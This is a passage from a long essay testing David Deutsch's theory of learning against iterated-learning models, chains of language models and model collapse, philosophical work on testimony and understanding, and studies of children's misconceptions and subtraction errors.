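So after one generation the chance that the learner holds B is about 0.63. The second learner's teacher may believe either B or A, so the chance that the second learner holds B is 0.626 × 0.626 + 0.374 × 0.094, or about 0.43. After *n* generations the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.32 after three generations, 0.23 after five and 0.20 after ten. If the first person had believed A instead, the chance of B would have risen from zero to the same 0.20.

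An example with 1,000 such chains shows why it settles there. When 800 people believe A and 200 believe B, about 75 of the 800 will have a pupil who ends up with B, and about 75 of the 200 will have a pupil who ends up with A. Individual chains keep switching, but the totals stay the same. Griffiths and Kalish explain the general result similarly, noting that the first teacher affects the chain once, while the prior affects it in every generation.

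The proof requires that learners can get from any idea to any other. If nobody ever picked the wrong colour, the pupils of a believer in B would all believe B forever. Griffiths and Kalish also stress that the prior need not be inborn. It includes anything that makes an idea easy or hard for someone to adopt, such as a limited memory or what she knows about other subjects.

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction in 2007 on 288 students in Louisiana, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student gave 50 more answers without correction, and the next student in the chain learned from those answers. In some chains, the first student learned that wider bars go with taller ones. In others, the first student's examples followed the reverse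 rule or a U-shaped relation, or paired widths and heights at random.

In 28 of the 32 chains, the students ended up with "the wider, the taller", usually within a few generations. Three chains settled on the reverse rule, and one did not settle. In most chains, the students had replaced whatever the first student learned with the rule people find easiest. But the students couldn't talk to each other, and their predecessors weren't trying to teach them. A teacher who wanted to pass on the U-shaped relation could have said that the height goes down and then up again.

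### What can hold an idea in place

This result depends on learners choosing between ideas at random. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always adopt the most likely idea. In the fruit example, such a learner believes B whenever she sees someone pick a yellow fruit, because B then has a probability of 0.692. Mistaken picks are then as likely to turn a believer in A into a believer in B as the reverse, so the chain ends up evenly divided, as if there were no prior. But if the prior for A were above 0.9, nobody would adopt B after seeing a single yellow fruit, and B would disappear in one generation.

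The result changes again if the two ideas often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose half the lessons don't help the learner distinguish between them, so she falls back on her prior and adopts A. In the long run about 92 per cent of learners will hold A, whether the prior for A is 0.51 or 0.89. A barely noticeable inclination can therefore produce an almost universal custom if everyone shares it. Nobody yet knows which kind of learner people most resemble, though in many laboratory tasks their choices roughly match the probabilities, as the theorem requires.

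Longer lessons also help. If each learner watches five picks instead of one, B still has an 85 per cent chance after five generations, though only about 21 per cent after a hundred. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, imagine a native speaker of Quenya, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented, who teaches it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another, and so on. By the theorem, the learners will eventually be teaching each other English. But Chazelle and Wang proved that Quenya can last for ever if the lessons keep getting slightly longer. For every learner in the fruit chain to have at least a 95 per cent chance of holding B, their formula, which gives more picks than necessary, sets 34 picks for the first lesson, 62 for the hundredth and 120 for the millionth.

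But few people learn a custom from only one person. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied to critics who, like Sperber, thought that inaccurate learning rules out explaining stable traditions by selection among ideas. In one of their models, learners often misread the people around them, but they observe several and lean towards the majority. This can keep a population stable even though each act of learning is unreliable. Suppose everyone in a large population of fruit pickers starts out believing B, and each learner watches five people pick one fruit each and follows the majority. About 99 per cent will go on believing B, even if one pick in ten is a mistake. If everyone starts with A, A lasts in the same way, so the starting belief has a permanent effect in this model.

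In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, learners drift towards attractors but also prefer some people's ideas to others', and these preferences alone determine the final outcome. Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that this happens only because the model treats attraction as deterministic. If attraction makes some changes more likely than others, but not certain, attraction also affects the outcome.

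In these examples, nobody tastes the fruit. Suppose B is true, and each learner watches one pick and also tries one fruit herself, which gives her the right answer nine times out of ten. If she treats the two as equally good evidence, the chain settles at 57 per cent for B instead of 20. This is the kind of advantage Deutsch claims for true ideas, and learners get it from the world even when their teachers are unreliable.

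| How each learner decides | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one pick, chooses at random by her updated beliefs | 63% | 43% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, but watches five picks by one teacher | 97% | 94% | 85% | 73% | 21% |
| Watches one pick, adopts the likelier idea | 90% | 82% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| Watches one pick and tries one fruit, chooses at random (B is true) | 81% | 70% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
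| Watches five people, follows the majority | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

*Chance that a learner believes B in the fruit example, where the chain or population starts with B.*

In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) asked how good communication has to be for knowledge to grow in this way. Their simulated learners estimate how often each of three outcomes occurs. Each learner makes one observation, then passes on its whole state of belief through a noisy channel, whose capacity the researchers varied. With a capacity below about seven bits, later generations did worse than the first. At somewhat higher capacities, they typically got worse for a few generations, then improved, then stopped improving. Above about ten bits, they kept improving almost as well as with perfect communication.

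So knowledge can accumulate without perfect copying, but whether it does may depend on a fraction of a bit. The model makes communication easier in one respect, by assuming that teacher and pupil share a code for entire states of belief. Deutsch thinks people have no such code and have to guess.

### Chains of language models

Language models are convenient for experiments like these because every learner in the chain can start from exactly the same point. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) built chains by questioning GPT-4 repeatedly. In one task they gave the model the results of ten coin flips and asked how many of the next hundred would land heads. They used its answer to simulate ten new flips, and asked again. The chains started with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. After 12 rounds,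 most answers were close to either 0 or 100 per cent, as in similar chains of people. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stayed the same throughout, so the chains revealed expectations already stored in them.

When developers train models on text that other models wrote, the weights do change, and the output can get worse. Rare words and constructions disappear, the text becomes more uniform, and eventually it degenerates. Researchers call this model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared it with iterated learning among people. They had two fairly small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each write 50,000 passages. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Because each copy was fresh, every learner started with the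 same biases.

Rarer forms were more likely to be lost. In the LLaMA chains, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Children and adults regularise rare verbs in a similar way, which is why English has kept its irregular forms mainly in its most common verbs.

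Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second set of chains, they discarded a random 30 per cent of the passages in each generation, which made no real difference. In a third set, a larger model checked whether a reader could answer questions from each passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether it could survive being summarised. They kept only the 70 per cent that did best on this test, and the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation.

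Discarding text helped only when something had first checked it for faults. This agrees with Deutsch's view that criticism keeps good ideas in existence, although here the critic was outside the chain and the learners criticised nothing. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models also avoid collapse if developers add the new text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Human readers have the same protection when they can go back to an old book instead of relying on the last person who read it. Guo and colleagues describe the link with the theorem as a similarity in structure, not a mathematical equivalence, because nobody has shown that training a network amounts to drawing an idea from Bayesian beliefs.

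### Ideas that nobody has thought of yet

The theorem assumes that every learner has the same fixed set of ideas to choose from and gives each of them the same prior. Deutsch rejects this assumption. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that a mind also contains ideas of its own making, which have never existed in any other mind, and that people use some of these to judge the ideas that reach them. One of the fruit pickers might notice that fruit in the shade stays yellow even when ripe, and realise that she should judge ripeness by softness, not colour. The theorem gives no probability for this, because softness was never among the options. Once she has thought of it, her pupils' options are no longer limited to red and yellow.

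A Bayesian could put every computable idea on the list from the start, as Solomonoff did, though no real learner could work through such a list. But the theorem also requires the prior to stay the same from one generation to the next. The prior includes everything else a learner knows, so it changes whenever people discover something about another subject. Someone who has watched films of astronauts pushing objects around a space station will find Newton's first law less strange than Newton's own readers did. The distribution that a chain of learners drifts towards can therefore move faster than the chain approaches it. The theorem applies best to a society where every generation brings the same expectations to what it learns, which would be very like Deutsch's static society.

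## Can being told something give a person knowledge or understanding?

A woman at a station asks a stranger when the next train to York leaves. He says "Nine," and now she knows. She hasn't tested any theories, and it is hard to find anything she recreated. Deutsch says his claim covers all learning, so it has to cover this. This kind of learning is very common. People know their own date of birth, for example, only because somebody told them.

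Several philosophers before Deutsch denied that telling people things is enough to give them knowledge. Some of their arguments are close to his, but they often meant something more demanding by "knowledge" than what a traveller needs to find the way.

### The doubled square

In Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates claims that there is "no teaching, but only recollection" (as translated in *Extract from Meno Dialogue*). To demonstrate this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides would be if the area were twice as big. The boy says they would be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and its area is 16 square feet instead of eight. The right length must be between two feet and four, so the boy tries three, which gives nine. Then he admits that he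 doesn't know.

Socrates goes back to the four-foot square, which consists of four copies of the original. He draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four lines form a tilted square in the middle. Each line cuts a copy in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet in total. Its side is the diagonal of the original square, 2√2 or about 2.83 feet. McGill University's *Plato's Meno* notes that this is a special case of Pythagoras' theorem, for a triangle with two equal short sides.

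Until he gives up, the boy does just what Popper describes. He makes two guesses, and counting the squares refutes them both. But Socrates supplies the idea that works by drawing the diagonals. The boy only agrees that each one halves a square, then counts the halves. He checks Socrates' conjecture, whereas Deutsch thinks the pupil has to supply the conjecture himself. Deutsch could answer that the boy still had to guess what Socrates meant by those lines. That is true, but that guess is much easier than thinking of the diagonal.

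Plato's own explanation was that the boy's soul had known the answer since before he was born. He also didn't think the boy had knowledge yet. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will need many more questions, asked in different ways, before he knows. Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that someone with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as someone who knows the way. He thinks knowledge is better because working out why an opinion is true keeps it from slipping away. By this standard, the woman at the station has only a correct opinion, which is enough to get her to York.

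### Words that tell us where to look

Augustine of Hippo, the Christian theologian, wrote *De Magistro* ("The Teacher") in about 389 as a conversation with his son Adeodatus. *Augustinian Pedagogy* (2021) quotes him asking who would be foolish enough to send a child to school to "learn what the teacher thinks". He argues that we learn nothing from a word unless we already know the thing it stands for, in which case the word reminds us of it. When he met the word *sarabarae* in the Bible, it didn't show him what it meant. Being told that it means a kind of head-covering helps him only because he has already seen heads and coverings. He concludes that we learn by looking. "I trusted my eyes, not the words of another," he writes, in a passage quoted in Nawar's *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding* (2015), although he allows that he may have known where to look because of the words.

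Adeodatus saw that learning by looking has a problem too. If a teacher takes a few steps to show someone what walking is, the learner could conclude that walking means going exactly that far. Deutsch starts from the same premise, that behaviour is ambiguous, some sixteen centuries later. Augustine replied that a person who watches a bird-catcher at work, if he is intelligent enough, will recognise the whole craft from the part he has seen. Augustine didn't explain how intelligence does this, and Deutsch, who would call it creativity, can't explain it either.

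Augustine's argument is weaker for sentences than for words. In Nawar's example, a man's neighbour tells him, "your cat ate my parrot". The man already knows what cats and parrots are, but he still learns something. Nawar therefore takes Augustine to mean that words can't give us sound new concepts. If you heard that churidars are long South Asian trousers, baggy at the hips and tight at the ankles, you might picture them correctly, but that would be partly luck.

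Another reading would bring Augustine closer to Deutsch. Myles Burnyeat proposed in 1987 that Augustine was talking about understanding, such as grasping a mathematical proof rather than just repeating it, and that each person has to work at this for himself. Nawar objects that Augustine's examples don't fit. One of them is the story of three boys who came unharmed out of King Nebuchadnezzar's furnace, which Augustine says he believes rather than knows. He means that hearing the story can't make him certain it happened, not that he doesn't understand why the king threw them in. If Nawar is right, this part of the argument is no use to Popper or Deutsch, who think that people can be mistaken even about what they see. Augustine later accepted that in ordinary speech we may say we know what trustworthy witnesses tell us.

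Thomas Aquinas addressed the same problem in the thirteenth century, in a part of his *Summa Theologiae* that New Advent publishes in English as *Question 117. The action of man*. He compared gaining knowledge to regaining health. Only a builder's skill can turn timber into a house, but a sick person may recover with or without a doctor, and even when a doctor provides food and medicine, the patient's body does the main work of using them. Similarly, people sometimes find things out by themselves, and a teacher helps the same process along. The teacher may offer examples, or simpler statements that the pupil can already judge, and may also set out the steps from principles to a conclusion if the pupil couldn't have put them in order alone.

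Aquinas also replied to the claim that words only remind us or tell us nothing. He argued that we can know something in a general and confused way without knowing it in detail. A listener who has never seen churidars knows about trousers, hips and ankles, and she learns from the description how to combine these ideas.

*Aquinas and Catholic Universities* describes Aquinas as treating all learning as personal research, which always involves "coming to see for oneself". Of these older writers, he is the closest to Deutsch on what a teacher does, but they disagree about how the pupil starts. Aquinas thought that every intellect grasps certain universal principles as soon as it meets them, and that pupils reason from these to what they didn't know. Deutsch thinks there are no such secure starting points, so the pupil has to guess.

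John Locke was harsher about relying on others. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he wrote that having other people's opinions float about in our brains makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. He compared such opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to use it. Yet Locke was also a clear example of a bucket theorist. He thought that the mind starts out like white paper on which experience writes, so he believed that the senses put knowledge into us even though he denied that other people's words do.

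The woman at the station can use what the stranger told her, since she will catch her train if she is on the platform at nine. Locke was thinking mainly of the sciences, where using an idea means applying it to new cases. A conclusion accepted on someone else's word may well be useless for that.

### Passing knowledge along a chain

Most philosophers now agree that we can know things because other people tell us, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, but they disagree about how and when. One long dispute is over whether a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker. Followers of David Hume say that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that three-year-olds are a problem for this view, because they haven't lived long enough to check whether their parents are reliable. Followers of Thomas Reid say that we may believe people unless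 we have a reason to doubt them. Their critics imagine someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge sides with Reid. Under his Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018) states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person is entitled to accept what somebody presents to her as true if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge compared conversation with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier lines available. When memory works properly, it preserves a result the person already had reasons for and adds no reasons of its own. Burge thought speech can do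 the same between two people. If a mathematician tells a student about a theorem, the student can share the mathematician's knowledge of it without being able to prove it.

*Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) criticises this comparison, and a hearer seems to do more than preserve what she hears. The stranger said only "nine". The woman had to work out that he meant nine this evening, and that he was talking about the York train. Burge could accept this, because he is asking what entitles her to the belief, whereas Deutsch is asking about the mental work it took to form it. Both could be right about the woman at the station. Because their questions are separate, much of the literature on testimony doesn't address Deutsch's.

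Some philosophers go further than Burge's comparison and say that a hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection. Suppose a detective, Dell, has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and another detective, Doris, has excellent evidence that Seth alone stole it. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief, and you are surely justified in believing it. But if you had acquired all their evidence, you would have strong evidence for two different thieves.

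In the simplest picture of transmission, a speaker can't give a hearer knowledge that the speaker doesn't have. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey likens this to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water to a fire. In 1999 she published a counterexample, which Graham and Bachman (2019) reprint in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*. Mrs Smith is a devout creationist at a school that requires her to teach evolution and keep her beliefs to herself. She reads reliable books, prepares reliable notes and teaches from them. She doesn't believe the theory, and since people can't know what they don't believe, she doesn't know that it is true. Yet her pupils come to know it by listening to her. Aquinas's comparison of teaching with medicine fits this case rather well, since a doctor can cure a disease that he has himself. Aquinas, however, held that a teacher must already have the knowledge.

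Defenders of transmission replied that the biologists who wrote the books knew about evolution, so the knowledge merely bypassed the teacher. In Peter Graham's later version of the story, a creationist teacher, Mr Jones, finds a fossil on a school trip and correctly tells the children that an extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He doesn't believe it, because he thinks the Earth is younger than that, so the children are the first people to know. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, imagine physicists whose religion forbids them to believe in a particle they have just detected. Those who discover it and those who check the result all report it honestly without believing it. In 2013 Burge answered such cases by saying that the chain of people possesses the knowledge collectively. Carter and Nickel doubt that we need to say this, because we learn from scientific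 instruments without supposing that the instruments know anything.

Lackey concludes that what matters is whether the speaker's words are reliable, not the speaker's state of mind. Popper would have welcomed this, since he thought that books contain knowledge whether or not anyone believes them. The case gives Deutsch only limited support. It shows that learning isn't the passing on of a mental state, because Mrs Smith never had the state that her pupils end up in. But when philosophers say that testimony "generated" the pupils' knowledge, they don't mean that the pupils created the idea, and the example leaves open the possibility that her sentences put it into them.

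Carter and Nickel also describe a case much like that of the boy who recites a page about the Moon that he can't understand. An eight-year-old repeats an internet company's instructions to his father, who can't telephone because he has laryngitis, and the father uses them to fix the router.

### What the hearer of "nine" contributes

In a 1960 lecture, Popper gave his own answer to how we know what others tell us. If someone asks how we know that a newspaper report is true, we can say that the paper heard it from an official, but then we can ask how the official knew, and we never arrive at a source that guarantees the rest. Popper concluded that we should welcome every source but treat none as an authority. Instead of asking where a report came from, we should ask whether it is true and look for mistakes in it. In the same lecture he said that people learn most of what they know by example,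 by being told and by reading, so he would not have denied that the woman learned something from the stranger.

On this view her belief doesn't need a justification. It is a guess about when the train leaves, and she can keep it as long as she finds nothing wrong with it. She checks it almost without noticing. If the stranger had said "twenty-seven", or if she could see the York train pulling out, she wouldn't have accepted his answer. She also interprets what he says. If he had said "half nine", an English listener would have taken it to mean 9.30, but a German might have turned up at 8.30, because *halb neun* means half an hour before nine.

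Philosophers who believe in transmission also require something like this readiness to criticise. Lackey describes a man, Bill, who cannot distrust his friend Sue. She tells him truthfully that she has seen an orca, and he believes her, but he would have believed her even if he had overwhelming evidence that she was lying. Lackey thinks Bill doesn't know that Sue saw an orca. Graham and Bachman note that a defender of transmission can agree, since such irrational trust may prevent the transmission of knowledge.

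All this establishes the weak reading of Deutsch's claim, that the learner interprets what she receives. It gives little support to the middle reading, that she guesses the idea and corrects her guess. The stranger's word picked out one of the day's 1,440 minutes for her, which is about ten bits of information. "Nine" could have meant many things, but one interpretation was obvious to her, and she had nothing to correct. If he was wrong, she will find out only when the train fails to appear. Someone who calls this conjecture and criticism has to count choosing the obvious meaning as a conjecture. The strong reading seems false here, because the woman didn't repeat the work of the person who scheduled the train, who had to fit it in among all the others on the line.

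Deutsch could reply that a departure time, like where someone parked this morning, is hardly knowledge in his sense. But then he shouldn't say his claim is true of all learning. He would do better to concede such cases and defend the claim for explanations.

### Being told why

Many philosophers would agree with Deutsch about explanations. In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) says the standard view in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge, is that testimony can't transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge. She quotes Linda Zagzebski, who thinks a good teacher can at most "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it.

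The British philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account in 2009 of what the student has to acquire. A person who understands why something is so has the right belief about the reason, and can also do the following, at least in favourable circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in her own words
- draw the conclusion from the reason
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason
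- give the reason when she knows the conclusion
- give a similar reason for a similar conclusion

A teacher may tell a child that the Moon changes shape because we see more or less of its lit half, and the child may repeat this and believe it on good authority. But if he has only the teacher's sentence, he can't work out what the Earth would look like to an astronaut standing on the Moon. The Earth also has a lit half, so it has phases too, and it looks full from the Moon when we have a new moon. Fortnow failed Hills's test in much the same way, because he had checked every step of Håstad's proof but couldn't give the intuition behind it.

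Hills thinks that such a child can know why the Moon has phases without understanding why. Other philosophers follow Aristotle and say that to understand something is to know its cause. If they are right, telling the child the cause gives him some understanding, and the astronaut question shows only that his understanding is incomplete. Much of the dispute depends on which definition of understanding we choose. Hills's view better fits what teachers look for, since they set problems that the pupils haven't seen before.

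Her view still allows a person to gain understanding by being told something. Suppose that nine o'clock passes with no train, and the stranger explains that a tree has fallen across the line. The woman understands at once why the train is late. She can put the explanation in her own words and say what a landslide would have done. Kenneth Boyd (2017) calls this easy understanding. It takes hardly any effort, because the explanation is simple and the hearer already has everything she needs to make sense of it.

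Malfatti considers three arguments for the standard view and rejects them all. The first is that understanding takes more effort than knowledge, but memorising a long telephone number takes more effort than taking in the news about the tree. The second is that people who want to understand something have to see it for themselves, whereas those who accept testimony rely on trust. But a person can do both. A child can trust his teacher that the Moon is a ball and then work out for himself what a half-lit ball looks like from the side. The third is that nobody can grasp something for another person. This seems right, but nobody can believe something for her either, and we still say that the stranger gave her knowledge.

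In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl argue that speakers can transmit understanding, under conditions quite different from those for knowledge. The Jowett Society (2022), a philosophy society at Oxford, heard a similar argument about stories. A story may be the best way to explain why two brothers no longer speak, because a listener who follows what each of them did, in order, will usually see why the quarrel got worse.

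In another paper, Malfatti (2019) argues that speakers can deliberately produce understanding in others that they lack themselves, as long as they properly understand the theory they are explaining. Mrs Smith could be an example. She understands the theory of evolution but thinks it is false, so she presumably doesn't use it to understand fossils, though her pupils may come to do so. Deutsch can use this case, because the pupils' understanding of fossils can't have been transmitted from their teacher if she never had any. They must have built it from what she said.

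It doesn't follow that they built it by the process of discovery. Hills lists what people who understand can do and leaves open how they became able to do it. Deutsch adds to the standard view the claim that they guess. Easy understanding is a problem for this claim, because the woman on the platform only has to combine familiar ideas. The child with the Moon, by contrast, has to think about light, distance and viewpoint all at once, and he has to do that himself, whatever he is told. If understanding always required conjecture, it would be hard to see why some explanations work immediately and others take a term of lessons. Deutsch can say that some guesses are very easy, but in those cases the speaker seems to have done nearly all the thinking.

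### Taking someone's word for right and wrong

Hills developed her account to address a puzzle about morality. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a usually reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find something unsatisfactory in this, although they would see nothing wrong with asking the same friend about trains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts hearing from a friend that a taco truck is open with hearing from him that it is wrong to eat the beef. Its *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* call those who distrust moral testimony Pessimists, and those who think it no worse than other testimony Optimists.

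One pessimistic argument is that Eleanor can't check her friend's record. The woman at the station will know by five past nine whether to trust the stranger again, but no such event will show Eleanor whether her friend was right. Still, people can discover that a friend notices things they miss. Karen Jones (1999) describes Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative and is bad at recognising sexism and racism. He has found that the women he lives with are better at it, so he takes their word. It would be strange to advise him to rely on his own judgement when he has good reason to think it is poor.

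Hills doesn't deny that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She can't tell whether it is also wrong to eat eggs, or mussels, which have no brain, or meat grown from cells, so she has to go back to her friend each time. She also can't act for the right reasons, which matters in her case but not for a traveller who only needs to catch the train. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, someone who refuses a steak out of concern for animals seems to deserve more credit than someone who refuses it because a friend said so.

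Paulina Sliwa (2012) replied that good people often ask for moral advice, especially when a question is hard or they suspect themselves of bias. A man dividing his late mother's belongings among his brothers and himself might ask a friend whether his plan is fair. If he changes it because she says it isn't, he is acting from a wish to be fair, and it would be harsh to give him no credit for that. Perhaps, then, Eleanor bothers people because she was lazy. She could have thought about her question and didn't, which would be a fault even if she had asked nobody.

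Deutsch believes that there are objective truths about right and wrong, and that people find them as they find scientific truths, by conjecture and criticism. He could accept most of what Hills says about Eleanor, because someone who has only the verdict doesn't know which of its details matter. But the Pessimists' complaint gives little support to his view of how people learn. Everyone in this dispute accepts that Eleanor received the verdict and that she may act on it for the rest of her life. She had to guess only what her friend meant.

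The problem comes later, if the friend was mistaken. Suppose the friend's view depended on a false belief about what fish can feel. Eleanor might read a study that corrects that belief and not realise that it is relevant to her own view.

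## Should teachers stop explaining and let learners find out?

Eleanor adopted her friend's verdict, but schoolchildren often form ideas that nobody taught them. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, questioned 60 American children, aged about six to eleven, on the shape of the Earth. Many said that it is round but has an edge people could fall off. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, some said that a person who kept walking would fall off onto another planet.

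Most of these seemingly muddled answers make sense as descriptions of an Earth the children had pictured for themselves. Twelve children seemed to imagine a hollow ball, with people living on flat ground inside it. Eight seemed to believe in two Earths, a flat one under our feet and a round one in the sky. Four thought of a ball flattened where people live, and two thought of a flat disc or rectangle. Only 23 described a ball with people all the way round it, and the other 11 gave answers that fitted no single picture.

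Nobody tells children that they live inside a hollow ball, but the idea is a clever way to reconcile three things. A child can see that the ground is flat, expects things to fall if nothing holds them up, and hears from adults that the Earth is round. In a later study of how children explain day and night, *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (1994), Vosniadou and Brewer argued that such expectations guide how children interpret what adults tell them.

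Other psychologists doubt that the children believed any of this, which weakens what would otherwise be excellent evidence for Deutsch. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the same test to 44 astronomers in Paris and Toulouse. Even when the researchers counted only each astronomer's most scientific answers, fewer than half were classed as having a coherent scientific picture of the Earth. The astronomers found many of the questions confusing. "Earth", for instance, can mean the planet or the ground. Six- and seven-year-olds gave more scientific answers than the astronomers when asked clearer questions, which began by having them imagine looking out of a spaceship window.

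*Is the world round or flat?* reports a multiple-choice test in which only 10 per cent of 59 children showed any sign of a picture like the hollow ball. Vosniadou's side replies that a child can pick the right answer from a list without being able to reason from it, much as a child can repeat a sentence about the Moon's phases. Nobes and colleagues think that young children have no theory of the Earth and gradually collect facts from the people around them until the facts fit together. This view is closer to the bucket theory, although only the child can fit the facts together.

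### Subtraction rules that nobody taught

Arithmetic provides firmer evidence, because a wrong answer is a row of digits and needs little interpretation. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many pupils who get subtraction wrong are following a definite procedure that differs slightly from the correct one, rather than being careless. To identify such a procedure, Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, required it to predict the exact digits of a pupil's wrong answers across a whole test. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, reported 76 faulty procedures among 1,147 pupils.

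Brown and VanLehn thought that pupils who get stuck invent a patch so that they can carry on. Suppose a girl has learned to borrow from the next column, but not what to do if that column contains a zero. Her problem is 305 − 109. She starts on the right, where 5 is less than 9, so she turns the 5 into 15 and writes 15 − 9 = 6. Now she has to take one from the tens column, but there is only a 0 there. She might get past this in two ways:

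- She skips the step. Then 0 − 0 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, so her answer is 206.
- She takes the one from the hundreds column instead, so the 3 becomes 2. Then 0 − 0 = 0 and 2 − 1 = 1, so her answer is 106.

The correct answer is 196. One hundred makes ten tens, and she needs only one of them, so nine should be left in the tens column. Both mistakes are common, though teachers don't teach either one. Some pupils switch from one patch to the other during a single test, which suggests they are making the patches up as they go.

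Other pupils go wrong without getting stuck. The textbooks that VanLehn studied introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. There, the next column to the left is also the leftmost column, and some pupils concluded that they should borrow from the leftmost. Given 365 − 109, they take one from the 3 and get 166 instead of 256. Their rule fitted every example they had seen, just as "going up by two" fitted 2, 4, 6.

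VanLehn concluded that pupils learn arithmetic mainly from examples, not from what the teacher says about them. He assumed that teachers usually say to take one from "the tens column". A pupil who had learned this phrase would still take from the tens column in longer problems, wherever the borrowing began, and nobody had ever seen a pupil do that. But many pupils may never have heard the general rule. In 1972 Badre, a researcher writing a program to learn arithmetic from a fourth-grade textbook, looked for a book that clearly stated how to add or subtract. He found that American children were supposed to work out the method from examples. So VanLehn's evidence shows what pupils do with examples, but it doesn't show that a clear statement of the rule would have failed.

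There are other reasons for caution. VanLehn's computer model of how pupils generalise from their lessons produced only 25 of the 76 faulty procedures, along with seven so strange that he doubted any pupil would use them. Pupils who settle on the correct procedure may not understand it. When he asked five adults who were good at arithmetic to adapt the usual methods, for example by adding from left to right, one could do none of his nine tasks and the others could do only some.

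VanLehn called this kind of learning "induction", a word Popper would have disliked, because he denied that examples can produce a rule by themselves. But both the patches and the "furthest to the left" rule look like guesses that nothing has yet corrected, as the middle reading of Deutsch's claim would lead us to expect. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has guessed "furthest to the left" can set 365 − 109 and show her that her answer is wrong. Pupils who guess need someone who can work out what they have guessed and find an example that refutes it, so this evidence seems to mean more work for teachers.

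### Deutsch on schools

Deutsch's own conclusions are mostly about compulsion. He told Naval that schools openly aim to make children obedient and to reproduce existing theories in them. If they fully succeeded, he argued, the next generation could not improve on this one, because it would have the same ideas and not question them. In his view, progress continues only because people get round these obstacles. He thinks even most parents who object to school share its theory of learning. Schools advertise that all their pupils will get A's, but he would prefer one that promised to make its pupils "more different than you can imagine".

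Deutsch's argument that a fully successful school would stop progress depends mainly on obedience. A student who has learned Newton's theory and knows that it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong is better placed to improve on it than someone who has never heard of it. Progress would stop if students thought they mustn't question the theory. Besides, if nobody can copy a theory into a child, no school could succeed in the way Deutsch describes, so his real worry must be the harm that schools do by trying.

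In the early 1990s Deutsch and Sarah Fitz-Claridge founded Taking Children Seriously, whose central idea is that parents can and should bring up children without making them do things against their will. When a parent and a child disagree, they are supposed to look for a solution they both prefer to what they first wanted. If a boy refuses to wear his coat, his father might discover that the zip scratches the boy's chin, or that it isn't really cold.

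Deutsch does not think parents should leave a child alone. He considers "do what you like" useless advice, because people already do what they like unless somebody stops them. He would first ask someone who wants to be like Michael Faraday what appeals to them about Faraday. If it was fiddling with electrical equipment, he might suggest some videos and tell them to ask somebody about anything they didn't understand.

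Naval objected that some decisions, such as taking a highly addictive drug, are irreversible, and that children who don't learn mathematics or music early may find it much harder later. Deutsch replied that many young people take drugs now, in a society that uses force to prevent it, so anyone who makes the first objection needs a reason to think that treating children as people would make things worse. That is fair, but Deutsch would need a reason for his view too, because the frequent failure of force doesn't show that fewer children would take drugs without it. He was willing to believe that young brains learn better but didn't think it mattered. He said that everyone has something they think all children should be forced to learn, and that learning all of these things would take several lifetimes.

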